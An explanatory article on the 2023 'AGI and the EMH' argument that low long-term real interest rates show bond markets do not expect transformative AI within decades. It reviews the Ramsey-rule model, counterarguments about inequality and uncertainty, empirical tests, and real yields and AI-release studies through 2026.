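# Trevor Chow's argument that real interest rates imply markets expect no near-term AGI

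## What is the argument, and who made it?

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would have been far higher if investors expected artificial intelligence to transform the world within a few decades, whether by making people enormously richer or by killing everyone. They concluded that either such AI is probably decades away or bond investors are making a very large mistake.

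In the title, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market by trading on it. In the essay, the authors mostly write about transformative AI, a wider term for AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They consider two cases: aligned AI, which acts in line with human values and raises economic growth to 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which does not act in line with those values and causes human extinction. Many outcomes could fall between these extremes, but using only two cases keeps the arithmetic simple. The authors' main point is that both would push interest rates up.

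Most forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive come from people who study the technology. Some extrapolate trends in computing power, and others survey machine-learning researchers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who claimed no special technical insight, proposed taking a forecast from the bond market instead, because anyone who buys a 30-year bond has money at stake in what the next 30 years will be like.

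### Authors and publication history

Chow published the essay on his Substack newsletter on 10 January 2023, and the authors cross-posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people worried about AI risk debate such questions. It won a $50,000 first prize in the 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, ran the contest to find essays that might change its views on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

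By November 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had turned the essay into a draft academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Its title page lists Chow's affiliation as Stanford, Halperin's as MIT, and Mazlish's as Oxford and the university's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre. Halperin is now an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia, according to the Mercatus Center's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026). In the interview, he discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not yet shown up in interest rates.

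The draft is more cautious in tone than the essay. The authors wrote in the essay's subtitle that "markets are not expecting aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years". In the draft, they focused more on evidence that growth expectations and real rates move together, including forecasts from 89 countries, and recommended watching real rates as "a promising framework for forecasting AI timelines".

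A further version, dated June 2026, is titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. By then other economists were building on the idea. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) started from its logic in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of how bond yields move when AI companies release new models. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cited it in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, which examines why American real rates have risen since 2020.

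### Real interest rates and market prices

A real interest rate is the return on lending minus expected inflation. If a bond yields 4% a year and lenders expect prices to rise by 2.5%, the real rate is about 1.5%, the yearly gain in what lenders expect to be able to buy. With an ordinary bond, an observer has to estimate expected inflation. Chow and his coauthors think errors in that estimate are the main reason earlier research on real rates taught so little.

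Inflation-linked bonds offer a way around the problem. These are government bonds whose payments rise with prices, so their yield is a direct market measure of the real interest rate. (A bond's yield is the annual return it gives at its current price; it rises when the price falls.) The American version, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), dates only from 1997, while British data go back to 1985. Chow and colleagues list several flaws in the measure: the yield includes some compensation for uncertainty about future rates, the bonds are harder to trade than ordinary ones, and they carry a guarantee against falling prices that has its own value. They judge these distortions to be fairly small, and the distortions are small compared with the changes in rates that transformative AI would cause in their model.

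Inferring from low bond yields that transformative AI is far off also requires the efficient market hypothesis. Chow and his co-authors hold a modest form of it. They say the price of a bond is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody can tell in advance whether it is too high or too low, because anyone who could would trade on the knowledge until the opportunity was gone. They also acknowledge a difficulty that the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. Judging whether a price is right requires a theory of what it should be, so every test of the market also tests that theory. For real interest rates, the theory is the Ramsey rule.

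### The Ramsey rule

The rule connects today's interest rate with the future through people's willingness to save. In the essay's notation it reads:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, such as the next 30 years, and g is the yearly growth of consumption over the same period. The discount rate ρ (rho) measures how much less people value a benefit because it comes later. It includes plain impatience, and it also includes the chance of being dead by then. The last term, σ (sigma), is the strength of the wish to smooth consumption, meaning to spread spending over time so as not to be poor in one decade and rich in the next. If σ is 1, someone whose consumption doubles gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar as before. A higher σ means that the benefit falls away faster. (In the academic paper the authors use the same letter for the inverse of this quantity.)

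Expected growth raises the interest rate because it makes people want to borrow. Suppose a person consumes $100 worth of goods this year and expects to consume $130 worth next year. With σ at 1, an extra dollar next year brings only 100/130 of the benefit of an extra dollar now, or about 77 cents' worth. At 3% interest, that person would rather borrow and spend some of next year's income now than lend. If most people are in this position, the interest rate rises until lending is worthwhile again, which here happens at around 30% plus an allowance for impatience. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1, both common values in economics. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%, which is close to normal experience, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

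The risk of extinction raises real interest rates through ρ, the rate of time preference. Chow and his coauthors imagine somebody who believes humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year, and that life will otherwise go on unchanged. If the real interest rate is zero, borrowing $10 costs this person only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be there to collect the debt. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%. Lenders with the same belief would also demand a high rate, because they might not live to spend the repayment.

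So people who expect abundance and people who expect doom both have reason to save less, and less saving raises interest rates. This is why the authors chose bonds over shares, whose prices would be harder to interpret. Unaligned AI would make shares worthless, while aligned AI would raise company profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and the second effect could be larger. A high share price for a chip-maker might therefore show that investors hope for aligned AI, but it could not show how much they fear unaligned AI.

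Bond yields should be high now if people will become much richer within the life of the bond, whether growth accelerates gradually in the years before advanced AI or jumps suddenly afterwards. The simple rule assumes that everyone knows the growth rate and shares in the gains. The link between growth and yields can weaken if people save more out of caution or if the gains go to a few.

### Rates at the end of 2022

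When the authors wrote, real rates were far below 31%. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year and being below zero as late as March. The 10-year rate was also 1.6%, up from below -1% in March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of -2.4%. Buyers who held it to the end would get back roughly 30% of the purchasing power they paid. They probably wouldn't have accepted such terms if they expected to be very rich, or dead, well before 2071. Real rates never rose above 5% in any of the inflation-linked bond data the authors collected, some of which goes back to the 1980s.

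The American 30-year real interest rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, from -0.4% to 1.6%. The authors thought high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than the release of ChatGPT that November, and they noted that the rise only brought the rate back to about its pre-pandemic level.

### A model with an uncertain arrival date

Comparing 1.6% with 31% is unfair to people who think only that transformative AI may come soon. The authors therefore built a small model in which both its arrival date and its outcome are uncertain.

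They based the arrival date on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to match a human brain and projected when computers would reach that level. The 2022 update of this forecast had a median date of 2040. Smoothed into yearly odds, it gives a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. They put the chance that the AI is unaligned at 15%, the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that had offered prizes for work on these questions. They assumed that aligned AI raises growth to 30% a year, that unaligned AI ends the human race, and that the economy grows at 1.8% a year until either happens. As before, ρ is 1% and σ is 1.

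The model gives a real interest rate of 2.8% at every horizon if there is no chance of transformative AI. Using Cotra's probabilities for its arrival raises the 30-year rate to 5.9%.

A rough calculation of our own, with the authors' inputs, shows where such numbers come from. Consider a bond that pays one unit of goods in 30 years. Its price today is the average, over all the futures that might happen, of

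(1/1.01)^30 × (consumption today ÷ consumption in 30 years),

with a zero for every future in which humanity is extinct. The yield is the steady yearly return that turns this price into one unit after 30 years. If transformative AI never comes, consumption grows at 1.8% throughout and the yield is 1.01 × 1.018 − 1, or 2.8%.

If transformative AI arrives at Cotra's pace and every arrival means extinction, the chance of no arrival in 30 years is 0.98^8 × 0.97^6 × 0.96^16, or about 37%. The bond has value only if AI doesn't arrive in that time, so its price drops to 37% of what it would otherwise be. The yield becomes about 1.028 × (1/0.37)^(1/30) − 1, or 6.3%, which matches the figure the authors report for AI that is certain to be unaligned.

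If the AI is certain to be aligned, the paper's figure for the yield is 5.8%. This differs from the figure for extinction by only half a percentage point, because a bond payment is worth little to people who have become very rich. If aligned AI arrives ten years before the bond matures, a decade of 30% growth makes people nearly 14 times as rich, compared with 1.2 times under ordinary growth. An extra unit of goods then benefits them about a twelfth as much as it would have without AI. After twenty years of such growth, the fraction is below a hundredth. The bond keeps much of its value only if the AI arrives in the last few years before the payment. By the same rough method, and counting the year of arrival as the first year of fast growth, including these late arrivals raises the bond's price from 37% to about 43% of its level without AI, which gives a yield of 5.7%, close to the paper's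 figure.

Two investors who disagree completely about whether AI will be safe should therefore still roughly agree on what a 30-year bond is worth, if they agree on when AGI will arrive. The timing matters a great deal, as the paper's results for different forecasts show.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
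| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's odds) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The last two rows assume that the yearly chance stays the same after the date given. The effect is so large because a 50% chance every five years leaves only one chance in 64 of reaching the thirtieth year without transformative AI. The authors also tried adding a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053, which would make people save more. Cotra's odds still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points.

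Chow and his co-authors acknowledge an obvious weakness in their model, which gives a real rate of 2.8% even without AI, when the actual rate was 1.6%. They reply that models this simple are known to overshoot, that adding precautionary saving (extra saving caused by uncertainty about the future) would lower the result, and that the informative number is the three-point difference between a world with Cotra's odds and one without transformative AI. That is a fair answer for the lower rows of the table, where rises of 6.5 or 13 points would be hard to miss in the data. It is less convincing for the upper rows. A 10% chance by 2043 adds half a point, which is less than the model's own error of 1.2 points and a quarter of the 30-year rate's move in 2022, which probably had nothing to do with AI. Low rates at the end of 2022 were strong evidence that bond investors did not expect transformative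 AI within ten years, and fairly good evidence that they did not share Cotra's forecast. They could not show whether investors thought the chance by 2043 was 10% or zero. Chow and his co-authors also say that one cannot work out an exact forecast from the market.

### Long timelines or a market error

Chow and his coauthors leave open whether investors are right, but they lean toward thinking so because they consider market efficiency a reasonable starting assumption. If investors are right, transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, and people with shorter timelines should revise them. They answer "Probably!" to the question of whether people should update their views because bond prices show no sign of very short timelines.

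Investors may instead be wrong, in which case real rates are much too low. Someone who believes this can borrow cheaply now or bet that rates will rise. The authors estimate that about $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone. They offer this partly as a challenge to people who say transformative AI is close but have not arranged their finances accordingly.

A third way to reject the argument is to doubt that the Ramsey rule would hold in a world with transformative AI, in which case low rates would reveal little about anyone's expectations. The authors thought the rule was too basic to economics for this to be likely, though they did not treat their conclusion as final. They called the argument the best existing "outside view" on AI timelines, meaning evidence that does not depend on a detailed account of how the technology will develop. They also described it as "only one model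 among a mixture of models" that a person should consult.

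## Could transformative AI leave interest rates unchanged, or lower them?

In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues reviewed the main families of economic models and found that growth raises real rates if it lowers marginal utility, the value people place on a little extra consumption. Growth always lowers marginal utility in the Ramsey rule. Other models allow exceptions, and several economists have used them to explain how AI could bring fast growth with flat or falling rates.

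### Uncertainty about growth

If growth is uncertain and its possible values follow roughly a bell curve, the Ramsey rule gains a third term:

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²Var

Var is the variance of consumption growth, the square of its standard deviation. The term is negative because uncertainty lowers interest rates. An extra dollar is worth far more to people if they turn out poor than if they turn out rich, so they save more when their future is uncertain.

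Our own example shows the size of the effect. Suppose σ is 2, and people who were certain of 2% growth now expect 4%. The growth term rises by 2 × 2 = 4 percentage points. If the variance also rises from zero to 0.02, the last term subtracts ½ × 4 × 0.02 = 0.04, or 4 points, and the interest rate does not change. That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, far more than consumption in rich countries normally varies from year to year.

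Much less uncertainty is enough if it concerns the long-run growth rate, because good years can't then be expected to offset bad ones. In a model by Andrews and Farboodi, AI sets a single unknown growth rate for the whole period, so the variance is multiplied by the number of years. Over 30 years, a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points would cancel the rise from 2% to 4%. That much doubt about AI is plausible, but it also implies about a 6% chance that consumption shrinks, on average, for three decades.

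Uncertainty can lower rates only if investors fear that AI might leave them poorer than they would have been without it. Chow and colleagues point out that the real rate must rise on news that raises consumption in some possible futures and lowers it in none. Their original argument therefore applies to an investor who used to expect 2% growth and now thinks it could be either 2% or 30%.

The prospect of a disaster short of extinction could lower real interest rates. A bond that still pays would be very valuable to people left in poverty, whereas it would be worthless if AI killed everyone. With σ at 2, a 1% chance that consumption halves next year lowers the one-year rate by about three percentage points, because each dollar repaid would be worth four times as much in that event. A 1% chance of extinction raises the rate by one point. The essay's two cases don't include a disaster that people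 survive.

Americans do not seem to be saving out of fear so far. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?* (2026), the personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI came to wide attention and is near historic lows. The same article finds that rising share prices are probably encouraging people to spend, so the low saving rate may hide some caution.

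### New goods and relative consumption

People benefit less and less from consuming more of the same goods, but new goods may be different. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, has shown that a steady arrival of new products can keep marginal utility high however much consumption grows. For example, someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 2045 has good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that if marginal utility stays high in this way, the prospect of aligned AI would not make people save less, so real rates would not respond to it.

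In January 2025, the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted an argument by Nicholas Decker that transformative AI could even lower interest rates (*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*). His example is television, which has become both cheaper and much better. If goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, a dollar will bring more benefit in the future than it does now. People should then save more, and rates could fall.

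Better quality alone does not necessarily lower interest rates. Suppose that doubling the quality of everything is as good as doubling the quantity. Each future dollar then buys twice as much, but the people spending it are already twice as well off. If σ is 1, these effects cancel and rates are unchanged. Rates fall only if σ is below 1, and they rise if it is above 1. Trammell's argument is stronger, because new products can keep people from running out of valuable things to buy. But new products have accompanied growth since the industrial revolution. If they were enough to break the link between growth and interest rates, that link should have been missing in the past too.

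Rates might also stay unchanged if people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Growth that lifted everyone equally would then leave an extra dollar as valuable as before. Chow and colleagues regard this as an extreme case, because rapid growth still raises rates if people care at all about their own standard of living. Comparison with others would matter more if the gains were unequal, since a person whose income stayed the same while the average multiplied would feel poorer and have more reason to save.

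### Unequal gains

Aligned AI could raise average consumption while wiping out most people's wages. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in the original essay that investors influence bond prices in proportion to their wealth. Rates should therefore still rise as long as the people with most of the money expect to get richer, even if most others do not.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, reached a different result in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The Ramsey rule with σ at 1 implies a rise of nine percentage points instead. Bond yields in the model fall slightly at every maturity, even when the economy adopts AI quickly, so Maresca advises caution about inferring AI expectations from yields.

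Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains from AI go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the price of safe bonds depends on households that own few risky assets. If those households expect AI to make their work less valuable, they expect to consume less in future, even as total output grows. They then want to save more, so they bid up the price of safe bonds, which lowers interest rates.

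The result depends on how much shareholders borrow. They expect to become rich, so they should be glad to borrow from worried workers at almost no interest, which would push rates back up. Borrowing to buy shares would also be very attractive, because in Maresca's model the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Shareholders will pass up that opportunity only if shares are very risky or if they cannot borrow much more.

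The 2023 draft also contains a reason to doubt that the wealthiest investors always set the rate. In models where people cannot insure against personal income risks, the rate depends on whoever most wants to save. These risks lower the rate, but growth still raises it by the usual amount if the risks are unrelated to total output. Automation might violate that condition, because it would both raise output and threaten wages.

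### High saving by the rich

Unequal gains from AI could also lower rates, because rich people save a larger share of their income. *What Explains the Decline in r\*?* attributes the fall in long-run real rates since the 1980s more to rising income inequality than to the ageing of the baby boomers, since high earners save much more than other people of the same age.

The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero applies the idea to AI. In the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI systems do work that people used to do, and the income goes to the owners of capital, who value wealth for its own sake. Once the economy has settled down, the real rate is

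r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to hold it. If θ is zero, the rate equals ρ however rich they are. If θ is positive, the rate falls as they get richer.

But the rate rises first. Building data centres and power plants takes resources that their owners would otherwise have consumed, and they postpone consumption only for a higher return. The rate falls after enough capital is in place. A 30-year bond could cover both periods, so its yield might move either way, depending on how long the construction lasts. Andrews and Farboodi mention that firms may wait before making an investment they cannot undo, which would hold rates down in the meantime.

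The effect of Caballero's mechanism also seems too small to offset explosive growth. The economy in the model moves to a higher level of capital and then stops growing. By the formula above, the settled rate cannot fall below zero, so it can drop by at most ρ, which is one percentage point at the essay's value. While the owners' consumption is growing, its growth rate still adds one for one to the interest rate.

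### Safer government debt

The yield on a government bond includes compensation for the risks of lending to that government. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that faster growth would reduce those risks. American tax revenue rises with the economy, but much government spending does not. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts, they calculate that when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, spending falls by only about eight cents.

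Faster growth therefore improves the budget. Kung and his coauthors estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt, now worth about $32 trillion. If investors fully took this into account, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds would fall by about 70 basis points.

This does not contradict the Ramsey rule. Kung and colleagues assume that real rates rise roughly one for one with growth in the long run, and without that assumption their $1.3 trillion would be $2.5 trillion. They argue that if government debt becomes safer, a lower risk premium could offset the rise in the safe rate, so that bond yields don't show it. But the risk premium in the yield is limited, while 30% growth would add almost 30 percentage points to the safe rate. The effect should also be weaker for inflation-linked bonds, because Kung and colleagues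 attribute more than a third of the fall in yields to lower expected inflation, and those bonds already protect their owners from inflation.

Investors might not count on a better budget anyway. Kung and colleagues note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, lists other things that could erase the gains, such as longer lives that raise the cost of old-age benefits, support for displaced workers, and a shift of income from wages to more lightly taxed capital.

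Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around AI model releases. They also checked whether the price of insurance against a US government default fell, and found no clear pattern. A lower risk of default is therefore an unlikely explanation for the fall in yields, although the insurance price does not capture every risk that Kung and colleagues consider.

### Competition for wealth before AI arrives

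Unequal gains can also push rates up, and by more than the Ramsey rule suggests. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI replaces all human workers when it arrives and that its earnings go to households according to the capital they own on that day. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI labour. Every household therefore tries to own more capital than the others before AI arrives, without knowing when that will be.

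In this model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, depending on the forecast of when AI will arrive, compared with about 3% without such competition. Thirty-year rates rise to about 12%, compared with 6% or 7% without it.

A rush to save would raise interest rates because owning capital brings both its ordinary return and a claim on future AI labour, while a bond brings only interest. Nobody will hold a bond unless the interest makes up for the lost claim. All the extra saving goes into capital and drives its ordinary return down. If bonds also counted towards a household's share of AI labour, the gap between the interest rate and that return would close, and the extra saving would tend to lower interest rates.

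Maresca's two papers differ mainly in who can own the assets that benefit from AI. Bonds must pay more to compete if everyone can buy those assets, but if many households hold only safe assets, fear of losing their wages makes them buy more bonds. The figures in the 2025 paper are probably too high for the real world, because the households in its model all expect transformative AI and start out saving around 80% of the economy's output.

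### The case of extinction

New products, unequal gains and safer government debt would affect bond prices only if people survived. Chow and colleagues note that rates would rise if investors expected AI to cause extinction, even if new goods or concern about status kept rates from responding to aligned AI.

If aligned AI had no effect on real interest rates, any rise would depend on the odds of extinction. Cotra's forecast and the essay's 15% chance that the AI is unaligned imply about a 9% chance of extinction within 30 years. By our rough calculation, this would raise the 30-year rate by only a third of a percentage point, compared with three points in the essay's model. If the AI were certain to be unaligned, the rise would still be about 3.5 points. Low rates would then be good evidence that investors do not expect AI to kill everyone within a few decades, but weak evidence about whether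 they expect it to make the world rich.

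## Do real interest rates follow growth, the risk of death and AI news?

The world economy has never come close to growing 30% a year, so economists have had to test the link between growth and real interest rates on much smaller changes in growth.

### Yields and later growth

In the January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues compared the yield on inflation-linked bonds at the end of each year with average real GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Their data began in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Using a line fitted to the data, they calculated that the American ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and that the British yield of -0.2% implied 0.7%. They warned that this took the fitted line "far too seriously", but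 both figures are far below the growth they expect from aligned AI.

The data contain less information than the number of points suggests, because the decades overlap. The decade after 1999, for example, shares nine years with the decade after 2000. Removing the overlaps leaves only ten separate decades for the ten-year comparison, and several of those cover roughly the same years in different countries. Slower population growth and longer retirements may also have affected interest rates. Chow and his coauthors acknowledge these problems and ran no formal statistical tests. They found a similar pattern in 39 countries, with data going back to 1954, when they compared bond yields and growth without adjusting either for inflation, but they gave this result less weight because inflation raises both.

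### Yields and expected growth

The Ramsey rule concerns the growth that people expect, which may differ from actual growth, so Chow and colleagues used surveys of professional economists for their November 2023 draft. The surveys, collected by the firm Consensus Economics, cover expected growth and inflation over the next ten years in 89 countries. To measure real rates, Chow and colleagues used yields on inflation-linked bonds for 14 countries, and for the larger group they subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds.

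The table gives their estimates of how many percentage points the ten-year real rate rises when expected growth rises by one point. All the figures come from the 2023 draft.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
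| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Every estimate is positive, and all but one (the 0.28) are significant at the 5% level. The authors trust the changes more than the levels, because they find the level of the real rate hard to measure precisely. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53. The essay calls this number σ and had set it at 1. At 0.53, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points instead of 28, which would still be obvious.

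However, expected growth explains only 1% to 10% of the variation in real rates in the comparisons of changes. A one-point rise in yields could therefore have many causes other than a change in growth forecasts.

The authors also left out cases in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point from one survey to the next, or real rates by more than three points, because they thought data from volatile times were too noisy. They report that including these cases doesn't change the direction of the results, and that most remain significant. But the main estimates are based on small revisions to ordinary growth rates, so applying them to growth of 30% means extrapolating far beyond the data.

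The correction for default risk looks too large. The authors used the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a government's default, and assumed that lenders would recover 60% of their money. At that recovery rate, a 2.5% yearly chance of default costs lenders 1% a year on average, but the authors subtracted the full 2.5% from the yield. They say that subtracting only the swap price, about 1% in this example, also gives significant results in the same direction.

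None of this proves that growth expectations cause higher rates. Forecasters can see bond yields, and other events may move both forecasts and yields. The authors planned to address this with announcements of new patents, which should change expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market, but in the 2023 draft that section reads only "In progress". The abstract of the December 2024 version, reposted by Climateer Investing (2025), says that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the June 2026 version more cautiously, as showing a positive correlation.

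### Why earlier studies found a weaker link

Earlier research generally found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Chow and his coauthors mainly blame errors in estimating expected inflation, which most researchers inferred from past inflation. In September 2023, American prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, while professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.7%. A researcher who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the real rate by one point, about twice the effect that a one-point change in expected growth has on the rate.

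When a central bank raises interest rates sharply, the economy slows, so high real rates coincide with low growth for a while. This effect fades as prices and wages adjust, which is why the authors look at bonds of ten years or more. Another problem with very old data is that estimates of real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared that governments would not repay them.

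These are good reasons to prefer the newer data, even though there is much less of it.

### The risk of death

Chow and his coauthors looked for direct evidence on whether a risk of human extinction raises interest rates and found almost none. They rely instead on research into how individuals behave when they expect to live longer or die sooner.

Two of the studies took place in Malawi. In the first, researchers compared places and periods with and without a new AIDS treatment. People who could expect to live longer because of the treatment saved more and spent more on education. In the second, researchers gave people accurate information about life expectancy, which many had underestimated. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

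A third study concerned Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60 years. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In an American survey, people who were pessimistic about their own survival also saved less, even after the researchers adjusted for income, cognitive ability and attitudes to risk.

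The results support the first step of the argument, that people who expect to die sooner save less. They don't show that interest rates would rise, because a farmer in Malawi has no measurable effect on the world's supply of savings, and leaving college early is a different decision from selling bonds. The studies may also understate the effect of an extinction risk, since people who save for their children still have a reason to save when only their own life is at risk, whereas extinction would leave no heirs.

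Chow and his co-authors give conflicting accounts of research on saving and the Cold War, when millions of people feared nuclear war at once. In the essay, they say that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In the draft, they report that Americans saved more when fear of war was greater, but that greater fear went with less saving in a comparison of 19 rich countries. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because many people would expect to survive a nuclear war and might save more to prepare for it.

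### Real yields since 2022

The American 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It had risen to 2.61% by 15 December 2025 (Multpl, *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, Treasury data) and 2.67% by 13 April 2026 (Trading Economics, *United States 30 Year TIPS Yield*). In mid-July it was 3.05%, the highest since the Treasury resumed selling 30-year inflation-protected bonds in 2010 (Real Investment Advice, *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields*, 2026). The yield at an auction on 20 August was 2.973% (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026).

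The ten-year real yield was also 1.6% at the end of 2022 but had reached only 1.92% by April 2026. It then rose to 2.438% at an auction in July, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026).

The increase came in two stages. Up to April 2026, the 30-year yield rose by 1.1 percentage points and the ten-year yield by only 0.3, which means investors mainly wanted a higher return for lending more than ten years ahead. From April to the summer auctions, the ten-year yield rose by 0.5 points and the 30-year yield by 0.3.

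Inflation probably explains much of the second stage. Tipswatch attributes the rise in real yields during 2026 mostly to an inflation shock, and Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to a jump after the war between the United States and Iran began. Inflation-protected bonds already compensate their owners for inflation, but higher inflation still raises their yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates by more than inflation rises.

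Heavy borrowing is another possible cause. Tipswatch mentions borrowing by both the American government and companies building AI. A Reuters columnist argues that AI is a major reason for higher yields, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in it over five years. Investment on that scale could raise interest rates even if nobody expected explosive growth, because the companies would compete with other borrowers for the same savings.

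Christensen and Rudebusch report that Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. He reasons that businesses will invest more and that households expecting higher wages will save less. Chair Kevin Warsh thinks AI will hold down costs and prices, which would let the Federal Reserve keep rates lower.

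Christensen and Rudebusch tested several explanations against daily bond prices. The natural rate rose by an average of 116 basis points (1.16 percentage points) across their four models from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. They then counted only the changes within three-day windows around particular kinds of news. The natural rate rose by 23 basis points around 52 events affecting the government's budget. It fell by 28 basis points around 26 AI model releases and by 23 basis points around Federal Reserve meetings. The increase therefore happened mostly on other days, and they call it a puzzle. They suggest that less international investment or the cost of moving to cleaner energy may have contributed.

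This test could miss expectations that change gradually, for example as companies report earnings, and it ends before the jump in 2026. But most of the rise in the natural rate came between 2021 and 2023. Since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, AI is unlikely to have caused much of the early increase.

Halperin has not treated the rise as a sign that investors now expect transformative AI. In a September 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast, he discussed the gap between AI's strong test results and its limited economic effects. In March 2026, he was still discussing with the Mercatus Center why rates had not responded. The 30-year yield has also only just reached the 2.8% that the essay's model gives for a world without transformative AI.

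AI has advanced much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the limit was about an hour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform very good professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs by 2050, assuming that it happens this century. A 30-year bond bought now would mature after that date, but its yield should reflect such a forecast only if investors also expect much faster growth or extinction.

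### How bond yields react to new AI models

Bond investors seem to pay attention to AI, since yields have moved systematically around the release of new models. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, starting early because outside experts often try a model before the public can. Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

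To test whether the falls in yields could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in every calendar year as there were releases, and measured the change in yields around them. With windows of 15 trading days on each side, random dates rarely produced such large falls. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, was 0.039 after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With the longer windows it was 0.132, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. A second test, which shifted the yield data backwards and forwards in time, gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.080 and 0.150.

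The results are clearer when Andrews and Farboodi separate good news about AI progress from bad. They classified each release by whether the expected arrival of general AI moved closer or further away on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where it moved closer, with corrected p-values of 0.007 for the shorter windows and 0.040 for the longer ones. In the shorter windows, yields also tended to fall more when the date moved closer by a larger amount, but this pattern was not significant in the longer windows.

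A few unusual events could distort a sample this small. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out certain combinations of two or three made the result statistically insignificant, although yields still fell. At longer maturities, the result held when the authors allowed for economic news and stock-market volatility. The result was still unusual when they compared the releases with other events that might move bond prices, such as Federal Reserve meetings and Treasury auctions.

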